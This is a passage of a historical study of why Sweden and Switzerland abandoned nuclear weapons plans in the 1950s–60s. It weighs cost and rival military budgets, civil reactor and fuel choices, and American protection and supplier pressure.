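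FOA opened a plutonium laboratory, learned to make the metal and refined its designs. But the official estimates that Jonter collected show that Sweden made less progress towards a weapon in a decade of waiting than one might expect.

| Year of estimate | Years from decision to first weapon |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 8–10, or about two fewer if Sweden hurried |
| 1958 | About 7 (prototype) |
| 1962 | About 10, or 6–7 with an immediate order for heavy water |
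| 1963 | 7 |
| 1965 | 5½ |

These figures are based on different plans, so the comparison is rough. The 1962 estimate is long because the group tied the bomb to a civil reactor programme that was running late. The 1965 estimate assumes a reactor built specially to make plutonium. Even so, the estimated time needed to get a weapon fell by only about two and a half to four and a half years over ten years. If Sweden had started in 1955 and kept to its timetable, it would have had a weapon by 1965.

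The same ten years helped the opponents more. They gained time to organise and an alternative to point to, first the test ban and then the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even the 1962 study group, which wanted the bomb, accepted that Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if the world agreed to ban nuclear weapons. The 1968 treaty fell short of a worldwide ban, but it was close enough to make a lone Swedish programme hard to defend.

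Whether the delay amounted to restraint at the time probably depends on the year. Until about 1961 Erlander had not settled his own view, so freedom of action was real indecision, and a bad enough crisis could have led Sweden to build a bomb. After he decided against the bomb, the policy was closer to a way of avoiding a fight over the question. The refusals of funding are the best evidence for this, because ministers made them without knowing how things would turn out.

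The Swedish government's clearest refusal came when keeping the weapons option open began to require more money. By 1965 the civil nuclear industry was planning its reactors without regard to military needs, so the armed forces could no longer rely on it to preserve the option. Their commanders complained that the policy of freedom of action had become too vague to plan around. They wanted to stockpile raw materials and carry out the construction work needed, at a cost of about 50 million kronor. FOA drew up a plan to meet their requirements and requested 6 million kronor in the 1966 budget. The government gave it 3 million, to be spent on studies of long-term defence planning.

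## The case that cost and rival military budgets decided it

In 1966 Swedish ministers withheld 3 million kronor from FOA, a tiny sum beside a defence budget of about 4.8 billion. Sweden could have found the money, so the cost explanation has to rest on competition within the military budget rather than on poverty. A nuclear arsenal would have taken money from aircraft, ships and infantry that the armed forces already had or expected to get. As officers and finance officials saw what they might lose, fewer of them wanted the bomb. On this view, politicians could refuse it fairly easily because its most powerful supporters had lost interest.

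### The Swedish services divide

In 1957 the Swedish military command, still led by Nils Swedlund, wanted nuclear weapons immediately. By the early 1960s the services no longer agreed. According to Jonter, the army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear money and feared that they would lose out in later budgets. The air force also had reason to hesitate, because it worried that the government might cut or cancel the expensive combat aircraft it was planning, later called the Viggen, to pay for the bomb.

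The best evidence for this comes from inside the defence staff. Gerner's *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era* describes what the historian Wilhelm Agrell found in the secret working papers behind the commander-in-chief's 1962 defence plan. In the spring of 1961 the air force's representative in the working group expressed reservations about nuclear weapons and wanted the group to make clear which conventional arms the same money could buy. At about the same time he told the group that the head of the air force, Torsten Rapp, shared his doubts. Rapp succeeded Swedlund as commander-in-chief on 1 October 1961.

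The defence staff decided to concentrate on recommendations that all the services could support and that stayed within reasonable economic limits, which nuclear weapons exceeded. Agrell argues that this was because, by about 1960, costs were rising and the air force, which would have no suitable aircraft to carry the bombs, mainly wanted to keep as much of its existing organisation as it could.

The finished plan was inconsistent. Its account of the threats to Sweden still implied that only nuclear weapons could defend the country effectively, while its recommendations assumed that conventional forces would be enough. Agrell concludes that the officers gave up the bomb first and adjusted their strategic reasoning afterwards. They had aimed to defend the country against any attack, however large, but now planned for a limited attack, in which a great power would not use all its forces against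 Sweden at once.

Changing American doctrine may also explain why Swedish officers' support for the bomb weakened. In the 1950s the United States relied on massive retaliation, the threat to destroy much of an enemy's territory with nuclear weapons early in a war. The Kennedy administration moved away from this, and its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, emphasised limited wars fought without nuclear weapons. If a European war might stay conventional, Sweden would have more use for tanks and aircraft and less need for a bomb. J. H. Garris, whose 1972 dissertation Gerner discusses, attributes the officers' change of attitude partly to McNamara and partly to the growing consensus in Sweden against the bomb.

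Agrell's account fits the timing somewhat better. Kennedy had been in office for only a few months when the air force asked what else the money could buy, and his administration's ideas were still taking shape. The new doctrine probably helped officers justify a choice they were already inclined to make for budgetary reasons. But the doctrine and the budget pressure came so close together that historians can't fully separate their effects using the working papers. Jonter also finds that military leaders still wanted to keep the nuclear option open and went on discussing tactical weapons.

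### What General Rapp asked for

As commander-in-chief, Rapp kept raising the nuclear question, which at first seems to conflict with the idea that the armed forces had given up. The US State Department's intelligence bureau tracked his requests. In May 1965 the bureau's head, Hughes (1965), passed on a report in *Swedish Military Chief Seeks Appropriation for Nuclear Weapons in Next Budget* that Rapp had asked to include the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons in the next defence budget. Hughes thought Rapp's chances were slim.

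Jonter describes a much smaller request, in which the commander-in-chief's 1965 report called the nuclear decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. Jonter is more likely to be right about what Rapp wanted, because the American note was second-hand and also mentions that Rapp, on a recent visit to Washington, had argued for more research to cut the time needed to develop a weapon from about seven years to three or four. The bureau's later reports describe similarly limited aims.

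The strongest evidence against the cost explanation comes from a July 1966 report, *Nuclear Weapons Question Continues to Plague Swedish Government* (Hughes, 1966). Hughes wrote that the military wanted only "a very modest outlay" on planning and research. According to Hughes, the government accepted the military's argument on security grounds but delayed mainly for political reasons. Its support in parliament was shaky, and a decision to start planning could have driven away enough left-wing Social Democrats to bring it down.

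The sums support him. FOA's request for 6 million kronor was about one eight-hundredth of the defence budget, and the 50 million that the commanders wanted for raw materials and construction would have been only about 1% of a year's defence spending. A government that wanted to keep the option alive could have paid for this without cancelling an aircraft. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* describes a contest between two persistent men, in which Rapp sought research funds and Erlander, who had privately decided against the bomb, kept putting off a decision on them.

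Larger cuts came soon afterwards. In January 1967 the government proposed a defence budget of 5.13 billion kronor for the following year, enough to cover expected inflation but about 545 million less than Rapp had requested. *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney, 1967), another report from the American bureau, attributes the decision chiefly to inflation and a weak balance of payments. The Social Democrats had also lost heavily in the 1966 local elections, largely because of rising prices. Defence spending would fall to about 3.7% of national output, below 4% for the first time in more than ten years.

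By then the air force's fears for its aircraft looked reasonable. The Viggen was taking so much of the budget that Rapp warned he might have to halve the number of air squadrons. Facing that possible loss, he was in a poor position to ask for a bomb as well. The head of the air force called the government's proposal catastrophic, and the defence minister, Sven Andersson, replied that the army could lead a "tenacious defense of territory". In the same month the governing party and the two centre parties told Rapp to study how the lower budget would affect the armed forces, and excluded nuclear weapons from the study.

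But these cuts cannot explain the earlier refusals. Rapp made his request in the first half of 1966, and the parties' defence commission failed to act on it. Andersson's explanation in January 1967 had little to do with money. Denney reports that newspapers quoted him as saying that Sweden showed it had no plans to build nuclear weapons by taking no steps towards them. He also agreed with an editor's suggestion that freedom of action could put pressure on the great powers.

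The American reports are better evidence of what Rapp asked for than of what the Swedish government would do. Burr notes in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* that the bureau predicted in 1957 that Sweden would probably have nuclear weapons within ten years. In July 1966 it still expected the government to authorise planning eventually if international controls failed, but eight months later it thought any such step extremely unlikely.

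Cost therefore best explains why the armed forces pushed less hard for the bomb after 1961. Swedlund had presented it as a necessity, but Rapp never persuaded the services to give up other equipment for it. The belief that American protection extended to Sweden made it easier for him to back away from the bomb. But the governing party first postponed the decision in February 1956, five years before the air force asked what else the money could buy.

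### What a Swiss bomb would have cost

In Switzerland the argument about money was also about how to fight. During the 1950s one group of officers wanted a mobile defence, with tanks and modern aircraft that could counter-attack in the open country north of the Alps. Another wanted a territorial defence, with infantry holding prepared ground in depth, which cost less and demanded less of a militia army. Either plan could include nuclear weapons, but the aircraft best able to carry them were part of the more expensive mobile defence.

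Etienne Primault, the air force commander, took the idea furthest. In November 1957 he told the national defence commission that with an aircraft that could carry atomic bombs to Moscow, such as the French Mirage, Switzerland could imagine striking an enemy on its own territory. Jean Rossel, a physicist at Neuchâtel, saw little sense even in defensive use. He wrote to the foreign minister in July 1958 that holding an Alpine redoubt with tactical nuclear weapons might defend the ground by sacrificing most of the population. The government's army reform of 1960 was a compromise between the two schools, and the defence concept of June 1966 moved towards territorial defence.

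The detailed cost estimates came from three scientists, who, according to Cerutti, in *Neutralité et sécurité*, worked on them voluntarily on top of their normal jobs. They concluded in November 1963 that Switzerland could probably afford nuclear weapons. Swiss defence spending was then roughly 1.2 to 1.5 billion francs a year, so their figures can be set against it:

| Estimate of November 1963 | Total | Average per year | Approximate share of annual defence spending |
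|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, over 35 years | 720 million francs | 21 million | 1.5% |
| Plutonium, over 27 years | 2,100 million francs | 78 million | 6% |
| Upper limit while building the plants | (no total) | 200 million | 15% |

The averages understate the annual cost during the construction years, which would have been much more expensive than the rest. The scientists thought the annual cost could stay below 200 million francs if Switzerland did not hurry, but that figure excluded the aircraft or missiles needed to deliver the weapons. The country also had too few specialists and little room for tests.

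Jakob Annasohn, the chief of the general staff and the senior officer arguing for the programme, presented the work to three ministers on 28 November 1963. He said that a Swiss bomb was technically feasible and not financially out of reach, but certainly outside the current financial plan. He personally thought that the 50 bombs in the study's first stage, the cheapest version of the programme, were too few to justify the investment. The planners had chosen that stage because the Mirage could carry such bombs.

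Willy Spühler, the minister for transport and energy, objected on other grounds. He called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense because it could attract a nuclear attack, and said he would have to vote no if the ministers were deciding then. He also worried that a weapons programme would keep young graduates out of Swiss industry for years, an effect the cost estimates didn't include. The meeting ended without a decision.

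Finance ministers did not always oppose nuclear weapons. In 1955 the Swiss finance minister, Hans Streuli, told colleagues that tactical nuclear weapons would make Switzerland's defence much stronger, and Cerutti reports that he later advised the defence minister to approach Sweden. Still, when the Federal Council ordered further studies in December 1958, it accepted the finance and customs department's condition that any money for them appear separately in the budget. This would make it hard for the military to hide a large programme among ordinary expenses.

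### The Mirage affair

On 25 April 1961 the Federal Council asked parliament for 871 million francs (828 million in some accounts) to buy 100 Mirage III S fighters. At the cabinet meeting where they chose the aircraft, ministers compared the Mirage with the Swedish Draken on performance and on relations with the two selling countries. The minutes contain no mention of nuclear weapons, but Cerutti thinks it likely that the general staff preferred the Mirage partly because it was better able to carry nuclear bombs.

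Three years later, on 24 April 1964, the Federal Council asked for another 576 million francs. Stussi-Lauterburg gives 576 million in his main account but 567 million in his summary, almost certainly because he swapped two digits. Either figure raised the price of the aircraft by about two-thirds, to more than 1.4 billion francs, which was about twice the estimate for 35 years of a uranium weapons programme.

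That same day, Annasohn asked the defence minister, Paul Chaudet, for 20 million francs to start nuclear work. Over three years the money would pay for a search for Swiss uranium, work on centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium), and studies of weapon technology and possible tests. The timing was very bad, because Parliament had just learned how much the price of an existing aircraft could rise in three years, and the 20 million francs was only the first payment on a weapon nobody in Switzerland had ever built.

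Parliament set up the modern federal state's first investigating commissions, which reported on 1 September 1964 that the government had misled parliament. Parliament cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57 and demanded a chief of armament and a clear separation between developing equipment and buying it. Primault had to resign, and Annasohn left at the end of the year. The affair had removed two of the most senior advocates of a Swiss bomb. It had also discredited their minister, Chaudet, who stayed until 1966 but was badly weakened.

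The Federal Council had already dealt with the nuclear request on 5 June. It told two ministries to spend about three years gathering material for a decision, but paid for only one expert on the general staff. Stussi-Lauterburg links this refusal to the Mirage affair, arguing that ministers would not grant 20 million francs that could lead to a bill of 720 million while another military project was overrunning. Cerutti calls the affair a turning point and says that every author he consulted does the same.

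The dates support a slightly weaker claim. The Council made its decision six weeks after asking for the extra Mirage money, but almost three months before the inquiry reported and before either officer had left. Ministers may have expected trouble. But they had already refused in 1960 to let the military approach foreign suppliers, and Spühler had spoken against a Swiss bomb five months before the overrun became public. The government was already reluctant, and the affair probably left it unable to ask parliament for money for a bomb even if it wanted to.

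In theory, 57 Mirages could still have carried the 50 bombs in the planners' first stage. But few members of parliament would have believed the next defence minister who promised them a large weapons project at a fixed price.

### Celio at defence and finance

Soon after taking over the defence ministry in January 1967, Nello Celio had his staff write a history of the nuclear question. He was surprised to learn from it that a year earlier the Federal Council had authorised fairly advanced studies, including work on centrifuges and fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run. The project had therefore continued after the Mirage affair, at least as research.

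In a May 1967 letter to his colleagues, which Cerutti quotes, Celio objected that if the defence ministry pursued this work, it would clearly suggest that Switzerland wanted to develop atomic bombs. He wanted his ministry to stay out of it completely, and he doubted that the studies were useful even for civil purposes. A lower price would not have met his objection, because he was worried about what the research implied.

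On 1 July 1968 Celio moved to the finance department. The following year federal finance officials refused to put 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development into the 1970 budget. That was around a thousandth of Switzerland's defence spending, so the country could almost certainly have afforded it. Streuli had used his authority as finance minister to encourage the bomb, whereas under Celio the same department blocked a small step towards one. This suggests that the minister's views mattered more than any fixed departmental interest in saving money.

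The armaments officials who steered the working committee of 1969–88 away from weapon design owed their posts to the reforms that followed the Mirage affair. They were also the people best qualified to judge how hard it would be to buy or build a bomb.

### Why Britain and France paid

Britain and France faced the same kind of choice and built the bomb anyway. French leaders wanted to keep level with Britain and to have a weapon of last resort in case the defence of West Germany failed. Supporters of the programme overrode the objections. If governments find the money for weapons they badly want, a government's complaint about cost may only mean that it doesn't want the weapon very much.

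The comparison with Britain and France is not quite fair, because their economies were much larger and a smaller state would have to give up more for each bomb. But the Swiss estimates make it hard to argue that the bomb was too expensive. Even if the uranium programme had overrun by as much as the Mirage purchase, it would have cost about 1.2 billion francs over 35 years, less than Switzerland had been preparing to pay for 100 aircraft. The estimates were optimistic, but the true cost would have had to be many times higher before a country as rich as Switzerland could not afford it.

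Cole argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force all at once, which partly answers the objection. Since the Social Democrats would not sacrifice the welfare state, the bomb had to compete with conventional forces for the remaining money. The budget limit was real, but it came from the governing party's priorities, and Cole concludes that politics decided the outcome. Similarly, the Australian Treasury, which resisted the Jervis Bay reactor, needed a prime minister willing to listen.

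Cost could still explain why ministers in both countries refused even tiny sums, if they were thinking about the arsenal that would follow. This is convincing for Switzerland in 1964, when the full estimate was available and parliament was furious about another weapons bill. It is less convincing for Sweden in 1966, when the military had offered ministers a way to shorten the lead time and decide later whether to build. Hughes thought the ministers held back mainly because defections from their own side could drive them from power.

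## The case that civil reactor choices closed the plutonium route

Until the mid-1960s, Swedish commanders expected the civil nuclear industry to supply most of what a bomb required, at little cost to the defence budget. One explanation for Swedish restraint is that commercial decisions about electricity closed this cheap route to plutonium, and that the government then declined to pay for an expensive one.

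### One industry for two purposes

The idea of a shared programme dates from December 1945, when Gustav Ljunggren, a department head at FOA, proposed that Sweden produce energy and treat plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, in which the bomb came first and civil nuclear power was the by-product. Jonter thinks the proposal set the course of the whole Swedish weapons effort.

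The 1949 agreement between FOA and AB Atomenergi put the idea into practice. The state owned four-sevenths of AB Atomenergi, and 24 firms, mainly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. The company had civil reasons for doing nearly everything FOA wanted from it. It needed uranium for fuel, and it planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel and burn the plutonium in reactors to get more energy out of the uranium.

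Sweden chose heavy-water reactors because they could run on its own uranium without enrichment. In the first years after the war the United States sold hardly any nuclear material abroad, and a Swedish enrichment plant looked too expensive and too difficult. In 1956 parliament adopted a programme known as "the Swedish way", which called for five or six reactors in ten years and for self-sufficiency in uranium, heavy water and plutonium. The Suez crisis that year made the plan more attractive by showing the risk of depending on imported oil.

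Christer Larsson, the journalist who thought Sweden had been six months from a bomb, also argued that the military had shaped the civil programme to suit its own aims. The government appointed Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer, to investigate, and in 1987 he concluded that the military plans had to adapt to the civil ones. AB Atomenergi's archives mostly support Forssberg. Jonter, who had full access to them, found that in the early years the company did only the work FOA ordered. Until the mid-1950s neither organisation knew how far the other had got in separating plutonium. Most of the company's staff were engineers who wanted to produce heat and electricity, so the military could count on them only while both sides needed the same things.

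### Cheap American uranium

In 1957 AB Atomenergi decided to build a uranium works at Ranstad with a capacity of 120 tonnes a year. Soon afterwards the United States cut its uranium prices sharply. A 1959 inquiry by the Delegation for Atomic Energy Issues, an official Swedish body, found that Swedish uranium would cost 70% more than American uranium. The delegation's members from private industry preferred to import, even if that meant foreign inspections, but the majority recommended going ahead with Ranstad for self-sufficiency. According to Jonter, another argument for Swedish fuel was that reactors running on American uranium could not supply a weapons programme, but secrecy kept this out of the official case.

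Enriched uranium became cheaper too, which removed the main drawback of light-water reactors for a Swedish utility. American fuel came with inspections and a promise of peaceful use, but these conditions hardly burdened a power company, because it had no plans to make weapons.

The effect of Washington's price cut is more certain than whether it was meant to stop other countries building bombs. Jonter wrote in 2001 that this was "presumably" part of American policy, and in 2019 stated it as fact. The Swedes suspected it at the time. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a chemist who had worked on plutonium for FOA, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the Americans were dumping enriched uranium for tactical reasons. Seaborg said the low price had no political purpose, then asked whether Sweden was planning nuclear weapons and said the United States took a very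 negative view of the idea. His denial doesn't settle much, since he would have been unlikely to admit to such a policy. But cheap fuel also helped American companies sell reactors.

In 1965 a private Swedish consortium ordered the country's first commercial light-water reactor, for Oskarshamn, from the Swedish manufacturer ASEA. The following year the United States guaranteed Sweden enough uranium for its first six power reactors until 1996, in return for a promise to use it only peacefully. In 1968 the state power company, Vattenfall, also ordered a light-water reactor. The Ranstad uranium plant had begun trial operation in 1965. By 1968 it had produced about 213 tonnes of uranium, less than two years' output at its planned capacity.

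### Heavy water and the reprocessing plant

Two other parts of the Swedish way, a heavy-water plant and a reprocessing plant, never got beyond studies and pilot work. The minutes of an October 1960 meeting between FOA and AB Atomenergi, which Jonter found in the company's files, help explain why.

AB Atomenergi expected to need about 250 tonnes of heavy water during the 1960s for its reactors at Ågesta and Marviken. Norway, where Sweden hoped to buy it, was making only 7 tonnes a year in 1953, though Swedish researchers thought it could raise this to 15. At the higher rate, with no other customers, Norway would have needed almost 17 years to supply 250 tonnes. The United States could provide heavy water for civil use at a much lower price than Norway or a Swedish plant. At the 1960 meeting, AB Atomenergi's managing director, Harry Brynielsson, said there was no civil need for a Swedish plant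 for the time being. Only a weapons programme would have justified one. The company gave up its pilot project in 1961, and the full-scale plant that planners hoped to build at Ljungaverk, in the north, was never built.

By 1968 AB Atomenergi had plenty of heavy water, about 202 tonnes, but some 164 tonnes of it was for the Marviken reactor and under American inspection, so Sweden could not use that portion for weapons.

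Plans for the reprocessing plant led to a dispute over who should pay. At the same meeting the company presented an estimate of 60 million kronor for a plant serving both civil and military purposes. Brynielsson questioned whether AB Atomenergi should bear the whole cost. Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, answered that the armed forces were unlikely to pay 60 million either, though FOA might find money for a pilot project. In April 1962 a detailed study nearly doubled the estimate to 116 million kronor, plus 21 million a year in running costs.

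By then AB Atomenergi, which had already chosen a site at Sannäs for a reprocessing plant, had a cheaper alternative. The company was a shareholder in Eurochemic, a joint European venture that was building a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium, where Sweden could send its civil fuel. Planners did not expect Swedish power stations to need a plant of their own before 1975. A weapons programme would have needed a plant under Swedish control years earlier. AB Atomenergi dropped the Sannäs project.

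### Ågesta and Marviken

Ågesta, which opened in July 1963, was a small prototype. Most of its 65 megawatts went to heating the Stockholm suburb of Farsta, and only 10 went to electricity. A working party under the commander-in-chief calculated in 1961 that Ågesta could supply enough plutonium for about two weapons a year if its American heavy water were replaced with heavy water that came without conditions. At that rate the planned arsenal of 100 would have taken 50 years. The military study group that reported in February 1962 rejected Ågesta because it would produce too little and cost too much to run.

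The group chose Marviken, a much larger reactor planned for a site near Norrköping. It also compared the costs of three versions of the programme, which Jonter gives as follows:

| Source of plutonium | Means of delivery | Cost of 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor built only for plutonium | Attack aircraft | 1,115 million kronor |
| Marviken, first type of fuel | Missiles | 1,812 million kronor |
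| Marviken, second type of fuel | Aircraft, missiles and submarines | 1,988 million kronor |

In 2008 prices these sums run from about 1.4 to 2.5 billion dollars. The three versions include different delivery systems, so the table doesn't show how much money a dedicated reactor would have saved. AB Atomenergi's studies are better evidence. The company compared reactors for FOA in 1958, 1960 and 1964, and each time it found that a reactor built only for weapons plutonium would be better than one that also produced power. In January 1962 ASEA reported that Marviken could not make the plutonium the military needed while also producing a considerable amount of power. These findings had weakened the case for Ljunggren's idea of plutonium as a cheap by-product before any Swedish utility ordered a light-water reactor.

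Marviken's designers then made the reactor useless to the military for reasons that had nothing to do with weapons. They wanted it to superheat its steam, which promised more electricity. Parliament had decided that Marviken should run on natural uranium, but the engineers thought that superheating would be too risky without enriched fuel. In 1964 the project ordered 40 tonnes of enriched uranium from Britain. Jonter dates the decision to load Marviken with enriched uranium to 1965 and considers the weapons question dead from that point. (He usually describes the uranium as American, although his own account of the fuel order names Britain. The heavy water was American in any case.)

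In theory, Sweden could have switched Marviken back to natural uranium after the first load. The defence staff warned in a memorandum that this would cause delay, cost far more and be difficult to hide. The engineers decided the reactor's superheating was unsafe, and removing it would have cost 40 million kronor and taken a couple of years. AB Atomenergi and its partners abandoned the reactor in May 1970 without ever starting it.

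### The Swiss reactor

Swiss industry made a similar shift. Swiss companies had been developing a national heavy-water reactor, and they built an experimental version in a cavern at Lucens, in the canton of Vaud. In 1964 the electricity utilities left the national project for an American light-water design. Work at Lucens continued without them until the reactor partially melted down in January 1969, which ended the attempt to develop a Swiss design.

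The Lucens accident probably had little effect on Swiss plans for a bomb. Enriching uranium, the planners' cheaper method, did not need a power reactor, and the Federal Council had refused the military's request for money long before the accident. If Lucens had succeeded, Switzerland would have had more experience with heavy-water reactors and perhaps a future source of plutonium, but its government would have been no keener on a bomb.

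### Why Sweden ordered no dedicated reactor

Sweden could still have built a bomb after the utilities made their choice. The government could have ordered a reactor solely for plutonium, fuelled it with uranium from Ranstad and paid for the missing plants. The 1962 study group calculated that a programme of 100 weapons between 1965 and 1975 would take about 5% of the defence budget.

According to the surviving files, military planners had two reasons for not pressing for such a reactor earlier. The first was cost, since the commander-in-chief's 1961 working party called it far too expensive. The second was that they wanted to prepare for a weapons programme without yet deciding to have one. The 1962 group preferred Marviken even though the dedicated reactor was the cheapest option by its own calculations, and it accepted that its plan for gradual preparation might use the civil programme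 more than was economical. The 1961 working party had also noted that if circumstances changed, Sweden could easily wind down a weapons effort that was part of the civil industry.

A dedicated reactor would have had no such cover, because its only purpose would have been to make plutonium for weapons. Under the 1958 rule, the government could hardly have built one without first asking parliament to approve the bomb. The planners were willing to pay extra for a reactor that let them postpone that vote.

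By September 1964 Marviken looked likely to use enriched fuel, and the military planners recommended separate reactors for weapons plutonium. This meant ministers could no longer keep the weapons option open by supporting an energy programme. They would have to fund a military one, and in the 1966 budget they refused to fund even the preparations.

The files are more informative about engineers and officers than about ministers. Jonter found gaps in the company's records and tried to fill them with interviews. Several of the company's reactor studies were still secret when he published in 2002. He concludes that Sweden had alternatives after it gave up heavy water, but that politicians would not accept their economic, technical and political drawbacks.

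The dates support him. Parliament withheld approval in 1958, and Erlander told Undén in 1961 that he had turned against the bomb. Both came before the first Swedish order for a light-water reactor, so the utilities' choice can't have caused either. Ministers may instead have let the heavy-water programme fail because they no longer wanted a bomb. The state owned most of AB Atomenergi and all of Vattenfall, so a government determined to have plutonium could have resisted the switch to light-water reactors. But the utilities had good commercial reasons for buying them, and the government kept supporting Marviken for the sake of energy self-sufficiency even after Sweden had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

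The reactor choices therefore explain when Sweden gave up the bomb better than they explain why. While the civil programme was moving towards using Swedish fuel and producing Swedish plutonium, ministers could keep the weapons option open at very little cost and without a vote on the bomb. If enriched uranium had stayed expensive, they could probably have continued until the treaty forced them to choose in 1968.

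## The case that American protection and pressure decided it

The United States supplied the cheap reactor fuel that drew Swedish utilities away from heavy water. It also sold Sweden missiles and secretly planned to help defend it. One explanation for Swedish restraint is therefore that parties and voters could safely reject the bomb because American nuclear weapons already protected them, and that Sweden had too much to lose by defying the United States. A nuclear-armed state's promise to defend another, whether formal or inferred, is called a security guarantee or nuclear umbrella.

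### The American paper of 1960

The best evidence that the United States meant to protect Sweden is a secret paper on Scandinavia by the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. According to the paper, if the Soviet Union attacked only Sweden, the United States should "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a NATO or United Nations response. The wording was firmer for a general war, in which the United States would help Sweden resist a Soviet attack as long as this did not interfere with its commitments to NATO. The published text does not mention using nuclear weapons to defend Sweden.

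Officials argued over this paragraph for months. In 1992 the Swedish government set up the Commission on Neutrality Policy to examine how far neutral Sweden had prepared to receive Western help. Its report, *Had there been a war* (1994), traces the argument through the American files. A draft from March 1960 simply required officials to be prepared to defend Sweden. On 1 April the secretary of state, Christian Herter, asked how the United States could do that without first telling Sweden and the NATO allies. He said that telling them would immediately raise the question of defending Austria and other states, and complained that Sweden would gain a great deal and give nothing in return.

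President Eisenhower removed the paragraph and approved a new version on 10 November. He did not adopt a stronger text from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted the United States to act alone if necessary to help Sweden. He also accepted that the sentence about an attack on Sweden alone would guide American planning but not NATO's.

Jonter finds no evidence that the Americans ever told the Swedish government of this intention. Their silence is unsurprising given how the plan was drafted, since keeping it within the American government avoided the problem Herter had raised. A 1952 American policy had also warned against letting Sweden think it could enjoy the benefits of NATO membership without the obligations.

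OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, says instead that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s. Such assurances would be much stronger evidence than an unspoken intention. But OSW mentions them only in passing, in an analysis of current Swedish policy, and Jonter's long work in the archives is the better guide. The Commission thought the 1960 paper might have guided American policy for the rest of the decade, but President Kennedy rescinded it on 2 May 1962, according to the editors of the published text.

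### What Swedish officers assumed

Swedish commanders may have felt protected without an American promise. Jonter thinks they noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. In his view, this made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up plans for a bomb.

The Commission on Neutrality Policy reports that until mid-1952 American officers distrusted Sweden, and Swedish military attachés in Washington had trouble learning anything of value. By the end of the 1950s, the Americans had become so open that the attachés thought they were in a favoured position.

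However, Swedish planners had expected Western help well before this. The 1954 report in which Nils Swedlund called for nuclear weapons also said that Sweden could not hold off a great power alone for long and should plan to last until others came to its aid. The only quick help he expected was Western strategic bombing. A defence ministry memorandum of 16 February 1956 listed Western atomic strikes on an invasion fleet as one possible form of direct help, but said direct help was unlikely in the first phase of a major war. It said Sweden would benefit more from Western attacks on Soviet bases and ports, which would tie down forces that the Soviet Union could otherwise use against Sweden.

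Swedlund therefore expected Western help but also wanted a Swedish bomb. These positions were consistent, because a bomb might have helped Sweden hold out during the weeks before help arrived. Officers would have considered the bomb unnecessary only if they believed that American nuclear help would come quickly or that the prospect of it would deter an attack.

Torsten Rapp, Swedlund's successor, was probably not so confident. He wrote in his 1965 report that Sweden, being outside the alliances, could not count on outside help, although he thought other great powers would have an interest in providing it. The report is not conclusive evidence, because the commander of a neutral country's forces had good reason not to write down a belief in American protection.

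The parliamentary defence committee that reported in early 1968 made the clearest Swedish statement about a nuclear umbrella. It assumed that any attack on Sweden would be part of a larger war, so an attacker would have to consider that another great power might use nuclear weapons against the operation, even though Sweden had none. The committee concluded that Sweden was in effect under the nuclear umbrella, much as its neighbours were. Its chairman, Karl Frithiofson, repeated the argument in a newspaper article and added that Sweden's non-alignment made little or no difference.

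This is strong evidence for the protection view because an official body cited the umbrella as a reason against a Swedish bomb. But the committee reported two years after the government had refused to pay for weapons preparations. It also inferred the umbrella from Sweden's position in Europe rather than from any American promise.

### Missiles and American leverage

American officials had more direct influence over what Sweden could buy. From the mid-1950s, as estimates of the cost of a Swedish bomb rose, Swedish officials explored getting nuclear weapons from the United States. According to a history of Swedish nuclear controls from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, the American government reacted negatively, and American law prohibited such a sale. Sweden therefore could not buy an American bomb to avoid the cost and delay of building its own.

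The United States was willing to sell Sweden conventional missiles. By mid-1959 Sweden had ordered 2,000 American Sidewinder air-to-air missiles for 10.2 million dollars, and that December it asked about buying or manufacturing other types, including the Hawk and Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles. Under the 1960 paper, American officials were to be ready to sell Sweden modern weapons or license their production there. They were not to supply nuclear warheads, and they were to discourage Sweden from making its own. Eisenhower wanted the State and Defense departments to approve the weapons sales case by case.

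Jonter argues that this dependence gave the Americans leverage. A Swedish government that defied them over the bomb would have risked losing missiles its air force wanted. American missiles also strengthened the conventional forces that were competing with the bomb for money. The National Security Council favoured strengthening those forces, noting that a Swedish bomb could divert resources from modernising them.

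It is harder to show that the Americans used their leverage. The 1960 paper deals with missile sales and the Swedish bomb in the same paragraph, but does not make the sales conditional on restraint. Relations cooled in the late 1960s because the Swedish government criticised the war in Vietnam, yet the two countries kept cooperating on military equipment, though the Americans might have reacted more harshly to a bomb. If the leverage mattered, it was probably because Swedish planners knew what they could lose, not because anyone in Washington threatened them.

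### Supplier pressure on Switzerland

Switzerland had no American guarantee, so protection is a weaker explanation there. Pressure from suppliers is more plausible, because Swiss industry wanted American nuclear technology and materials.

*Reconciling Neutrality and Reality*, by the State Department historian Tudda, describes how this worked in practice. In spring 1963 two Swiss companies each asked to import 10,001 curies of tritium, a form of hydrogen that is used in luminous watches but can also boost the explosion of a nuclear weapon. Together, the requests exceeded the American limit of 20,000 curies by two curies. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a pledge of peaceful use and periodic visits to Swiss facilities. Reinhold Steiner, the scientific attaché at the Swiss embassy, replied that his government would rather not get involved in such special safeguards. The Americans approved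 the exports only after he gave a personal assurance that Switzerland would accept their safeguards rights.

The Soviet Union was concerned too. In December 1964 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained to the American secretary of state that Switzerland had signed the partial test ban but still refused to renounce nuclear weapons. He thought the Swiss might turn peaceful technology to military use.

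In 1965 Switzerland and the United States negotiated the renewal of their 1956 agreement on civil nuclear energy. The Swiss seemed willing to accept strong safeguards, including checks on private firms that handled plutonium. They also wanted a supply of nuclear material for thirty years, but the American draft offered only five to seven. The State Department's negotiator came to support the longer term and recommended it in July.

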